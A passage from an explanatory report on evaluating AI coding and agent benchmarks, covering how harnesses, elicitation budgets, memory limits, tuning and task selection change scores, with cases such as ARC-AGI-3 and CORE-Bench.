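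*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found much smaller differences. It tested two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, with one attempt at each task:

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% |

With MiniMax, Goose differs from each of the other two harnesses by 8 points, the largest gap. The 95% interval for Goose against OpenCode runs from -18 points to exactly 0. With Qwen, the gap between those two is 2 points, with an interval from -12 to +8. The paper's failure breakdown shows slightly fewer solved tasks than its pass-rate table, which would make the largest gap 10 points.

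These results give no clear sign that the harness changed the pass rate, but they don't show that it had no effect. The interval for Qwen also includes a 10-point loss in Goose. Harnesses with equal totals can also differ on particular kinds of task. On tasks that required writing code from scratch, OpenHands-SDK solved 69% and the other two solved 38%, although each figure covers only 16 attempts. The harnesses also differed by up to 40-fold in the tokens (units of text) they used per solved task.

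Other comparisons of established harnesses show gaps similar to the limits of 2 to 5 points that Liu and Han found for production harnesses. Red Hat's *Coding Agent Leaderboard v0.1.3* lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 86.8 on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code and 83.4 in OpenCode. *The Scaffold Effect* cites Terminal-Bench 2.0 results for Claude Opus 4.5 of 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another.

### Why some gaps are larger than others

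Many large gaps between harnesses involve one that is weak or poorly suited. The leaderboard's general-purpose harness lacked an editor, and the research harness for GAIA appears to have suited Claude Sonnet 4.5 badly. Developers of mature products have had time to fix such problems, and their products often end up with similar features.

Even established harnesses can produce very different scores. Kimi solved 48.9% of the SWE-bench tasks in OpenCode but 10.6% in Codex CLI. A plausible explanation is that the harness's tools differ from those the model was trained on. The API that connects the harness to the model can also affect the score. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points on τ-bench between its own API and the standard one that many harnesses use.

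Task length probably matters too, because the risk of error accumulates with each step. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the attempt. An attempt of 20 steps then has an 82% chance of avoiding such an error, and one of 200 steps only 13%. A better harness that cuts the risk per step to 0.1% raises these figures to 98% and 82%, a gain of 16 points on the short task and almost 70 on the long one. The results in *When Agents Fail* fit this explanation, since the gaps were 28 to 74 points on LOCA-Bench, which has long planning tasks, and only 4 to 11 on VitaBench. But the benchmarks also differ in other ways, and none of these experiments varied length alone.

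Scores near the top or bottom of the scale leave little room for differences between harnesses. On Vals AI's leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, updated on September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0% of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent, which has very few features, and the next two models scored above 96%. A richer harness could add at most 3 or 4 points to these scores, even if it helped a great deal on harder work. At the bottom of the scale, all three harnesses in *The Scaffold Effect* failed every attempt at system configuration.

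*The Scaffold Effect* gave its three harnesses nearly the same system prompt and the same written advice on debugging and testing, while *When Agents Fail* left each harness's own prompts in place. Standardising the prompts removed one of the usual differences between harnesses, which could also partly explain why *The Scaffold Effect* found smaller gaps.

The crossed study doesn't clearly support Epoch AI's claim that harnesses matter most for weaker models, though the claim is plausible because a strong model can work around a poor tool. On the SWE-bench tasks, MiniMax's score varied by 32 points across harnesses and Qwen's by 12, although MiniMax's best score was the highest of the four models and Qwen's was the lowest.

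### Why a single correction doesn't work

If a harness added the same number of points to every model's score, evaluators could subtract that number and compare models across harnesses. Two of the models in *When Agents Fail* show why this doesn't work. These are their scores on the 45 SWE-bench tasks:

| Model | Codex CLI | OpenCode | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 36.1 | 32.2 | -3.9 |
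| MiniMax M3 | 30.6 | 62.8 | +32.2 |

The average change is about +14 points. Adding it to each model's score in Codex CLI would predict 50 for DeepSeek and 45 for MiniMax in OpenCode. Both predictions are wrong by 18 points, and they put the models in the wrong order. The effect of the harness depends on the model, which is called an interaction. This is also why the winner changed from one harness to the next in the earlier three-by-three grid of models and harnesses.

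Other benchmarks have similar reversals. On the web tasks of Online Mind2Web, Kapoor and Stroebl found that Claude models did better in the Browser-Use harness, while OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 37.8% in CORE-Agent to 62.2% in Claude Code, while Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 51.1% to 42.2%.

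Gundlach and colleagues looked for such interactions across the whole leaderboard. Some harnesses helped almost every model, and about as many had mixed effects. On GAIA, two models kept the same order in both harnesses only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On CORE-Bench Hard, models that ranked higher in CORE-Agent tended to rank lower in Claude Code. That last result is based on little data, because the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page lists only four models, all made by Anthropic.

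They also asked whether the model or the harness better explains performance at a given cost. Predicting each system's score from only its cost and the benchmark explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the harness improved the prediction more than adding the model did. In the most extreme cases, switching to a specialised harness gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost.

This doesn't mean that harnesses matter more than models in general. Most of the comparisons are with the leaderboard's general-purpose harness, and Gundlach and colleagues note that a weaker baseline would have made the other harnesses look even better. They also warn that the specialised harnesses may be too closely tailored to their own benchmarks to work as well on others.

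### How to choose a harness

Evaluators have to choose a harness when they compare models, but not when they compare complete systems, which already include one. Epoch AI considers a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent usually sufficient for comparing models, and recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the best that current AI can do. A claim that one model is better in general still requires testing the models in at least two harnesses.

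An evaluator who can run only one harness can get some guidance from other models' results. *When Agents Fail* measured how close each harness came, on average, to each model's best score across the four harnesses, counting only valid completions. OpenCode reached 87% of the best score, Pi CLI 77%, Codex CLI 74% and DeepAgents 64%. The paper then chose a harness for each model using the results of the other two models. This method selected OpenCode every time. OpenCode was the best harness for MiniMax and Kimi, and was less than 3 points behind the best for Qwen. A good default can therefore exist even when no correction works for every model, although this test covered only three models.

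Before the main evaluation, the evaluator should test the candidate harness:

1. Read its prompts and tool descriptions next to the benchmark's instructions, and look for contradictions. Look for leaked answers too. Kapoor and Stroebl had to discard one harness for τ-bench after they found that its prompt contained examples from the benchmark itself.
2. List the steps that the harness performs by itself. If the benchmark claims to measure one of them, hand it back to the model or limit the claim to the system.
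3. Run every model on a few tasks that won't count towards the result. Record failed tool calls, crashes, timeouts and empty submissions separately from wrong answers. A model that fails mostly for technical reasons needs a repair or another harness.
4. Make repairs on these trial tasks only, then fix the harness's version and settings. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark.
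5. Decide how to score attempts that crash after solving the task. For MiniMax on the SWE-bench tasks, DeepAgents led Codex CLI by 31.1 to 30.6 under the official scoring, but trailed by 25.6 to 30.6 when only valid completions counted.

### The smallest useful check

The smallest crossed design runs two models in each of two harnesses, with the same tasks and limits throughout. Both harnesses should work properly but differ in design, such as a minimal one and a full product, because two similar harnesses would probably rank the models the same way even if a different harness would change the ranking. If each model has a native harness, those two are a natural choice.

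The evaluator then calculates how much each model gains from switching to the second harness, and subtracts one gain from the other to get the interaction. In the example above, MiniMax gained 32.2 points and DeepSeek lost 3.9, so the interaction is 36.1 points. If the interaction is near zero, the gap between the models is about the same in both harnesses. If it is large but the same model leads in both, the evaluator can report which model leads, but not a single margin that holds across harnesses. If the order changes, the evaluator can only report a separate ranking for each harness.

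With few tasks, this check detects only large interactions. Suppose each of the four combinations tries 100 tasks once. If all the pass rates are near 50% and the four results are independent, the standard error of the interaction is 10 points, and the 95% interval is about ±20 points. The check would then detect an interaction of 36 points but not one of 10. Halving the interval takes four times as many tasks. The actual interval is usually somewhat narrower, because tasks that are hard in one combination tend to be hard in the others.

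For A and B, which are 3 points apart, even running the check on all 500 tasks would leave an uncertainty of up to about 9 points either way. The check could show that the harness has an effect far larger than the 3-point lead, but a result near zero wouldn't rule out an interaction large enough to reverse that lead.

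## Set budgets and elicit each model's capability

If system A solves 310 of 500 tasks in a well-chosen harness, the other 190 results show only that its model failed in that harness, with those settings and limits.

A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper on methods for uncovering hidden capabilities, notes that people have sometimes discovered new capabilities in a model long after its release. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better prompting, tools and harnesses improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

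Evaluators under-elicit a model when they give it a poor prompt or too small a budget of steps, tokens, time or memory, so its score understates what it can do. They over-elicit it when they fit the prompt or harness so closely to the test that the score overstates how well the model would do on new tasks.

### How to tell why an attempt failed

METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, separates "spurious" bottlenecks, which an evaluator could easily fix, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. The log of an attempt usually gives a first indication of which kind the agent hit.

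| Cause of failure | What the log typically contains | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Step or token limit | The attempt stops exactly at the limit, often in the middle of an edit or a test | Raise the limit |
| Timeout | A timeout message follows a slow command or a slow reply from the model's API | Allow more time, or rerun at another time of day |
| Memory limit | The computer kills a process or the whole container, often during an installation | Allow more memory |
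| Unsuitable tool format | The harness rejects one call after another, although the model describes the right action | Change the format or the harness |
| Sampling setting, such as temperature (the randomness of the model's word choices) | The model repeats itself, or its text becomes incoherent | Use the developer's recommended settings |
| Lost history | The model repeats a failed step, or guesses at something it saw earlier | Keep or summarise the older steps |
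| Lack of ability | The tools work and the attempt ends well within its limits, but the answer is wrong | See whether the task still fails after the other checks |

An evaluator can see in the log where an attempt stopped, but not always why it failed. An agent that hits a limit of 50 steps may have needed only five more, or it may have spent the last 30 repeating the same useless edit. The evaluator has to raise the limit and run the task again to find out. METR warns that evaluators underestimate a model when they overlook a fixable limitation and overestimate it when they dismiss a real failure as spurious.

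Extra features in a harness can keep a model from showing its full capability. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), a Qwen model solved 31 of 100 puzzles in a plain loop but only 18 in a more elaborate harness, which it struggled to operate. After training in that harness, it solved 47 to 52, and part of what it had learned was how to use the harness.

Some failures start outside the model. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a set of robotics tests, ran Google's Gemini 4 Argon in three harnesses. When a content filter blocked one of the model's replies, Antigravity CLI ended the session, Codex resent the request, and Claude Code asked the model to continue. The paper suggests that these different responses may explain part of the difference between the model's scores in the three harnesses.

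Failures that occur because the harness dropped part of the history are the easiest to mistake for lack of ability. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, gave the model gpt-6-luna 200 short artificial tasks that required a fact from an earlier step, with ten answers to choose from. With the full history, the model solved all 200. When the harness dropped the earlier step, the model still solved all 200 if it could look the fact up again. If it couldn't, it solved only 15 (7.5%), close to the 10% expected from guessing.

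### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Lost history also had a large effect on ARC-AGI-3, a prominent public benchmark of turn-based puzzle games whose rules the agent has to work out by playing. The score compares the agent's actions with those of human players, so it isn't simply the share of games solved. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the day OpenAI launched it in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness on the same set of games, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

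The Standard harness is the same for every model. It keeps a record of the observations and the model's visible replies, but it discards the model's private reasoning after each action and drops the oldest turns when the record gets too long. The model has to write down whatever it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserved the private reasoning between requests and summarised older turns, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

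ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
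| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 35.9 points, and at high effort it is 45.1. In the Standard harness, the score was still rising at the highest level, so more effort might raise it above 62.7%. In the Provider Adapter harness, effort barely changed the score. Each score comes from one run because ARC Prize doesn't average over several, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores may be chance. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, but every run in the table cost more.

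OpenAI had already investigated the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how researchers read the model's attempts and saw it think for a long time before each action without making progress. They traced this to the harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each turn, so the model had to work out the game again every time. The harness also cut off the record beyond 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

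OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but an experiment with another company's model also found a large effect. Lencevicius ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games, where the gap between the two harnesses was 63 points, and changed one harness feature at a time. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them closed 86% of the gap if the harness also kept the Standard instruction that invites the model to take notes. Without that instruction, summaries closed 43%, and feeding the model's earlier private reasoning back to it closed the rest. These percentages are rough because each configuration had only one run per game. They suggest that a model can close much of the gap without access to its earlier reasoning, provided its notes and summaries keep the right facts.

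Astra's 62.7% can be used to compare it with other models that ran in the Standard harness, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8%. Its 99.9% shows what it can do with the memory features its developer intended, so that score is more useful to someone who will use those features or wants to know the model's upper limit. The 99.9% doesn't show how Astra compares with a model that had to play without them.

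OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* nevertheless listed 99.9% in the same row as Sol's 7.8%, and claimed that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". A footnote disclosed that two settings in Astra's harness had been changed, which OpenAI described as a better match for real use and not aimed at this benchmark. The news site TNW traced Sol's score to the Standard harness in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and admitted that its launch coverage had repeated the mismatched comparison. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement.

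ARC Prize called the result a milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). It noted that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. It also defended the Standard harness, arguing that a future AGI should be able to win with only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI raised the usual objection to a locked harness, that its models learn to work with retained reasoning, which the minimal interface removes. ARC Prize now reports the two results separately.

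### CORE-Bench: a better harness and corrected grading

In the ARC-AGI-3 case, only the harness differed. A score can also jump because someone corrects the grading at the same time, as happened in December 2025 with CORE-Bench Hard. In each of that benchmark's 45 tasks, an agent must install and run a scientific paper's code and answer questions about the results.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 42% on CORE-Bench with the leaderboard's own harness, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code and reported a far better result, which the leaderboard's team checked. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that changing only the harness raised the score from 42% to 78%, or from 19 tasks solved to 35. Correcting the grading then raised it to 95%, or 42 of the 44 tasks that were kept.

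The automatic check had two kinds of fault, which together affected eight tasks. For tasks that always produce the same numbers, it allowed no tolerance and rejected answers that differed by a tiny rounding error. For tasks with ambiguous questions, it accepted only one valid interpretation. After reading the model's answers, the team graded all eight tasks as correct, and it also removed another task that needed a dataset no longer available online.

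The harness therefore accounts for about 36 points of the rise from 42% to 95%, and the grading for about 17. Claude Code can't be credited with the whole rise, because the 42% still uses the old grading. That grading might also have marked some of CORE-Agent's correct answers as failures, although the team found that such errors mostly came to light with capable agents, which solved tasks in ways the benchmark's designers hadn't expected.

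Both scores come from single runs on few tasks. If the two runs were independent, the 95% interval for the 36-point gap would be about ±19 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard also lists the model at a higher reasoning setting with the same 42.2%, so more reasoning didn't raise the score. The run in Claude Code cost less, $87 against $169.

The team couldn't say why the harness mattered so much. One hypothesis is that Anthropic had tuned the newer Claude models to work with Claude Code. Another is that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, hindered a stronger one. The older Opus 4.1 had done better in CORE-Agent, which is consistent with both hypotheses. An evaluator should repeat the elicitation for each new model, because a harness that worked well for an earlier model may limit a newer one's performance.

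The team declared the benchmark solved because of the 95% score. It had planned to open a private set of test papers once an agent passed 80%. The score would have been just under 80% with the new harness but without the corrected grading.

### When extra memory makes the tasks easier

The limits of the computer that runs the attempts can also change a score, even when the model, harness and grading stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that began when the company's scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks in the company's runs were failing because of container faults, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability.

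Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of processing power and memory for each task. Software that runs containers has one setting for the resources it reserves for a container and another for the limit above which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The official leaderboard used a provider that let containers exceed the recommendation temporarily.

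Anthropic then ran the benchmark in six configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommendation (1x) to no ceiling at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Three of the configurations show the pattern:

| Ceiling on resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x the recommendation | 5.8% | – |
| 3x the recommendation | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
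| None | 0.5% | About 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Between 1x and 3x, errors fell by 3.7 points, but the change in the success rate could easily have been due to chance. Most of the attempts that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that every crashed attempt would otherwise have succeeded.

Extra memory made the benchmark more stable up to about 3x, but above that it made the tasks easier. Above 3x, errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every prevented crash had become a success, that would explain less than half of the rise. The rest came from attempts that could now use approaches the lower memory limit had ruled out, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive test suites.

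In one task, `bn-fit-modify`, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing Python's large data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit the container crashes before they write any code. Others program the mathematics with Python's standard library, which works under either a tight or a generous limit. The memory limit therefore affects models that rely on large packages more than those that write lean code, and it could change how two models rank as well as their scores.

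Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for several of its own models, though its size varied. The company hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, because those tasks need less memory. That would still be about half of the 3-point gap between systems A and B.

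Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a reserved amount of resources and a ceiling, far enough apart to absorb brief spikes but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it considers a ceiling of 3x the reserved amount reasonable. A p-value of 0.40 doesn't prove that scores stay the same up to 3x, and the multiplier doesn't necessarily apply to other benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, partly because of unsuitable resource limits.

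Time limits and the model's API speed can matter in the same way. Anthropic's staff noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because replies slow down when many people use the service, but they didn't measure the effect. They advise readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched the configurations.

### When tuning goes too far

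An evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts and tools until the score rises may be fitting the setup to the test. Chance alone can produce an apparent gain. Suppose ten versions of a prompt are equally good, each with a true pass rate of 60%, and a single run's score varies with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the ten will score about 64.6% on average. That 4.6-point gain is larger than the gap between A and B, and on average it would disappear in a new run.

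*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined an automated form of such tuning, in which an AI agent repeatedly reads the logs of earlier attempts, rewrites the harness and tests it. Earlier studies of harness evolution had tuned the harness on the same tasks used for the final score. Wang and colleagues gave the method five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with three models and access to the tests, and the average pass rate rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. When a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, the evolving harness solved 79.0% of tasks and the original harness solved 82.0%. Much of the apparent benefit came from making more attempts, and the improvements carried over poorly to tasks outside the tuning set.

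The same study found that revising the harness for each game helped considerably on ARC-AGI-3, where attempts are long and give detailed feedback. But such gains can mislead when the claim is about a model's general ability, because they may reflect the knowledge that went into the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's own paper, reports that a hand-made harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, while on another game the model scored 0% with and without it. Someone who tested only the first game would wrongly conclude that the harness had improved the model's general ability.

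Tuning for only one of the compared models is also unfair, but harder to notice. In its launch table, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% on the main part of FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, against 53.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 53.4% for Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote attached only to Astra's scores, the model received an extra message telling it, among other things, to avoid unrelated changes and follow the project's conventions. OpenAI adapted the message from its product and didn't optimise it for the benchmark. Even so, the scores are so close that a one-point advantage would decide the order.

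The table also lists each model's best score at any effort level, which is another way to pick the luckiest run. For example, it lists 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, although the model scored 98.6% with more effort.

### Tune first, then test

The best protection against over-elicitation is to tune on a separate development set and leave it out of the result. In 2024, METR recommended eliciting on development tasks first, then running the test tasks with a fixed token budget and number of runs. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests three sets with no tasks in common: two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final result. The guidance formally excludes agents but notes that many of its practices apply to them.

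These shares are only a rule of thumb, and on a small benchmark they make the final score less precise. If an evaluator kept 125 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for the final result, the standard error of a 62% score would double from about 2.2 to 4.3 points. It may be better to tune on tasks from the larger SWE-bench collection that aren't in the Verified set, and keep all 500 for the comparison. Many of those tasks are flawed, so the evaluator would have to check them first.

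Once a trial run has exposed the faults in the setup, every model should get the same tuning effort, for example ten prompt versions and two days of work. The prompts can differ if the claim is about what each model can do. A record of each change and its effect, including changes that didn't help, lets others judge whether one model got more tuning.

The evaluator should also set the budgets on the development tasks, doubling the limit on steps or tokens until the score stops rising by more than chance would explain. An invented example shows why one limit isn't enough:

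| Step limit | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56% | 47% |
| 100 | 61% | 58% |
| 200 | 62% | 65% |
| 400 | 62% | 66% |

A leads by 9 points at 50 steps, but B leads by 3 at 200, and both results are correct for their budgets. Reporting the whole curve lets a buyer with a small budget choose A, and lets a safety team that wants to know the upper limit look at B's results at the largest budgets. That team should also consider how much a realistic attacker could spend, as the AI Security Institute does in its own elicitation work.

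If the model doesn't know its step limit, the evaluator can plot the whole curve from one set of runs by allowing every attempt 400 steps and recording when it finished. An attempt that submitted a correct solution at step 80 counts as a failure at a limit of 50 steps and a success at a limit of 100. This doesn't work if the harness tells the model how many steps remain, because the model might have worked differently under a different limit. Comparing memory limits always requires separate runs.

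A curve that levels off shows only that more of that resource no longer helps. Another harness may still raise the score, as it did for Astra. Evaluators should raise other budgets until the score stops rising, but not memory, because a generous memory allowance can make the benchmark easier. They should keep memory within the range the benchmark specifies, use the same setting for A and B, and publish it with the scores.

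## Choose which tasks and attempts count

After settling the harness and budgets, the evaluators of A and B still have to decide which tasks count toward the score and how to treat attempts that crashed, timed out or broke the rules. If these choices depend on how the attempts turned out, they can greatly raise a system's score even though the system hasn't changed.

### How an unchanged system appears to gain 20 points

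Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. A system always solves 30 of them, never solves another 30, and solves each of the remaining 40 half the time, so its pass rate is 50%. In one run, it fails the 30 tasks it never solves and about 20 of the 40 it sometimes solves.

Its developer then rewords the prompt, which has no effect, and tests the new version only on those 50 failures. It has an even chance of solving each of the 20 uncertain tasks among them, so it solves about 10, and the score on the 50 tasks rises from 0% to about 20%. But the new version would also fail about 10 of the 50 tasks that the old one solved and the developer left out, so the pass rate on all 100 tasks is still about 50%.

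Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Some tasks are among the failures because they are hard, others because the system was unlucky, and the bad luck doesn't carry over to the next run. If a system solves task *i* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the share of its own failures that it will solve at a second try is about:

apparent gain = Σ *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)

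The numerator is the expected number of tasks that the system fails once and then solves, and the denominator is the expected number of failures. In the example, the fraction is 10/50. Tasks that the system always or never solves add nothing to the numerator, so the size of the illusion depends on how many tasks the system solves only some of the time.

In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them, solved 10 in every run, and solved the other 35 in only some runs. Overall, 200 of the 1,024 attempts succeeded. If the 35 tasks were equally hard for the agent, rerunning it on its own failures would produce an apparent gain of about 8 points.

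If a developer adds the 10 newly solved tasks to the 50 solved originally and reports 60%, that figure is the share of tasks solved in at least one of two attempts, so a fair comparison would give the old version two attempts as well. To test whether a change helps on hard tasks, a developer can use one run to choose the tasks and then run both versions on them again. In the example, the old version would also solve about 10 of the 50 tasks it had failed, and the gain would disappear.

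### Other ways of selecting on outcomes

Evaluators sometimes drop tasks that all models or no models solve, because such tasks don't help to rank the models. Suppose that every model in a study, including those used by A and B, solves 250 of the 500 tasks, and that none solves another 100. On the remaining 150, A solves 60 and B solves 75. Dropping the other 350 tasks changes their scores from 62% and 65% to 40% and 50%. The gap grows from 3 points to 10, although the difference is still 15 tasks. The filter can't change the order of A and B, but a new system that solves 20 of the 100 tasks no earlier model solved gets no credit for them.

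The same filter can distort an analysis of how agents fail. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, used repeated runs from METR's data to estimate whether an agent's risk of failure rises as a task goes on. An estimate of 1 means the risk is constant, and a lower estimate means it rises. In simulations, dropping the tasks that all or no models solved raised the estimate by 0.149 to 0.322. Without the filter, the error was between -0.021 and +0.010.

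"Hard" subsets often consist of tasks that earlier models failed. If the evaluator reuses the runs that defined the subset, those models score zero by construction, which exaggerates any new model's improvement. Rerunning the earlier models removes the part of the gain that comes from luck, but a new model with different weaknesses still has an advantage because the tasks were selected for the earlier models' weaknesses. OpenAI avoided this with SWE-bench Verified by defining the "hard" subset as the 45 tasks that human annotators expected to take more than an hour.

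Choosing the best of several variants, like the luckiest of ten equally good prompts, also selects on outcomes. Nguyen tried several changes to the coding agent on 48 tasks and then tested the leading candidate on new tasks, three times in all:

| Candidate | Lead over the baseline when chosen | Lead on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.2 points | -0.35 points |
| 2 | +1.0 points | -0.39 points |
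| 3 | +5.2 points | +4.10 points |

Even the third candidate missed the significance level that Nguyen had set in advance. Nguyen calculates that the best of five variants would lead by 2.4 points on average even if none of them differed from the baseline. All five variants were ahead when the first candidate was chosen, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The baseline had its worst result of three sessions in that comparison, and a baseline score that is low by chance raises every variant's lead.

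As with tuning, the remedy is to select on some of the data and score on the rest. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) used this method to check a reference score, which came from picking the best of three simple rules on the same data used to score them. Repeated random splits showed that this score was too high by 0.011 on average and by 0.046 at most.

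### Drawing a subset before any result is seen

An evaluator who can't run the whole benchmark can draw tasks at random, which makes the score less precise but doesn't systematically favour either system. Choosing tasks by their descriptions or by human time estimates also avoids regression to the mean, although the subset may represent the full benchmark badly. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) tested fourteen strategies on ten agent benchmarks, and none of them used agents' results to choose the tasks.

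Using earlier agents' results to choose tasks can give a better subset, as long as the new agents resemble the old ones. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) measured how well a subset reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of agents, where a score of 1 means the same order. A method fitted closely to earlier results reached 0.99 on Terminal-Bench, but in the worst cases it fell to 0.48 on SciCode and 0.56 on Online Mind2Web. The paper attributes these drops to overfitting, which appears when the population of agents changes.

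A small subset of tasks is a poor basis for comparing agents with close scores, however the evaluator picks it. *cua-speedrun* (2026) compared three ways of choosing 32 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, and tested each on agents whose results had not been used to choose the tasks. On average, the subset score differed from the full score by 4.42 points with the best method, 5.08 with random selection balanced by difficulty, and 8.08 with a method that modelled each agent's ability. All three errors are larger than the gap between A and B.

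### Tasks that will not run

Some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. Epoch AI explains on its SWE-bench page that it leaves out 16 Verified tasks that don't run reliably on its computers, for example because their tests need internet access. OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, although Anthropic used all 500 for later releases.

Such exclusions are fair if the evaluator identifies the tasks without looking at any agent's results. Nguyen kept only the 579 of 653 tasks for which the benchmark's reference solution passed the tests and an empty solution failed them. Publishing the list of excluded tasks also helps. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) names all 23 omitted tasks and describes them as problems whose solutions did not reliably pass on OpenAI's infrastructure.

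A reader can calculate how much the missing tasks could matter. If a system solves a share *s* of the *n* tasks scored, out of *N* in the benchmark, its score on all *N* lies between these limits:

lowest = *sn* / *N*

highest = (*sn* + *N* − *n*) / *N*

A system that scores 75% on 477 of a benchmark's 500 tasks has solved about 358. If it would fail all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full benchmark is 358/500, or 71.6%. If it would solve them all, its score is 381/500, or 76.2%. The score could fall further than it could rise because the system solved most of the tasks that were counted.

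The real effect is usually much smaller than these limits. Epoch AI calculates that excluding its 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points. But 11 of those tasks had already been solved in at least one run on the official site, and removing all 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's score there only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

Limits of this kind can also show which of two models would lead on the full benchmark. At launch, GPT-5 scored 74.9% and OpenAI's earlier model o3 scored 69.1%. According to *Introducing GPT‑5*, OpenAI used the same fixed set of 477 tasks for all its runs. Even if o3 had solved all 23 missing tasks and GPT-5 none, GPT-5 would still lead by about 0.9 points on the full benchmark. The exclusions therefore can't explain its lead, although chance or a difference in prompts could explain part of it.

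OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* announced a month later that the company had fixed the problem and now reported on all 500 tasks. GPT-5's score in that announcement was 72.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding*. If nothing else had changed, GPT-5 would have solved only about 7 of the 23 restored tasks, which would make them much harder than the rest. But the 2.1-point difference could also come from chance or other settings.

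Changes like this make it hard to track progress. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) examined 57 model cards (the documents that developers publish with their models) from seven companies. Only a third of a card's agent results used the same benchmark, version, subset and harness as the results for the company's previous flagship model. When two evaluators have excluded different tasks but published results for each task, a reader can rescore both systems on the tasks that both evaluators kept.

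### Removing flawed tasks

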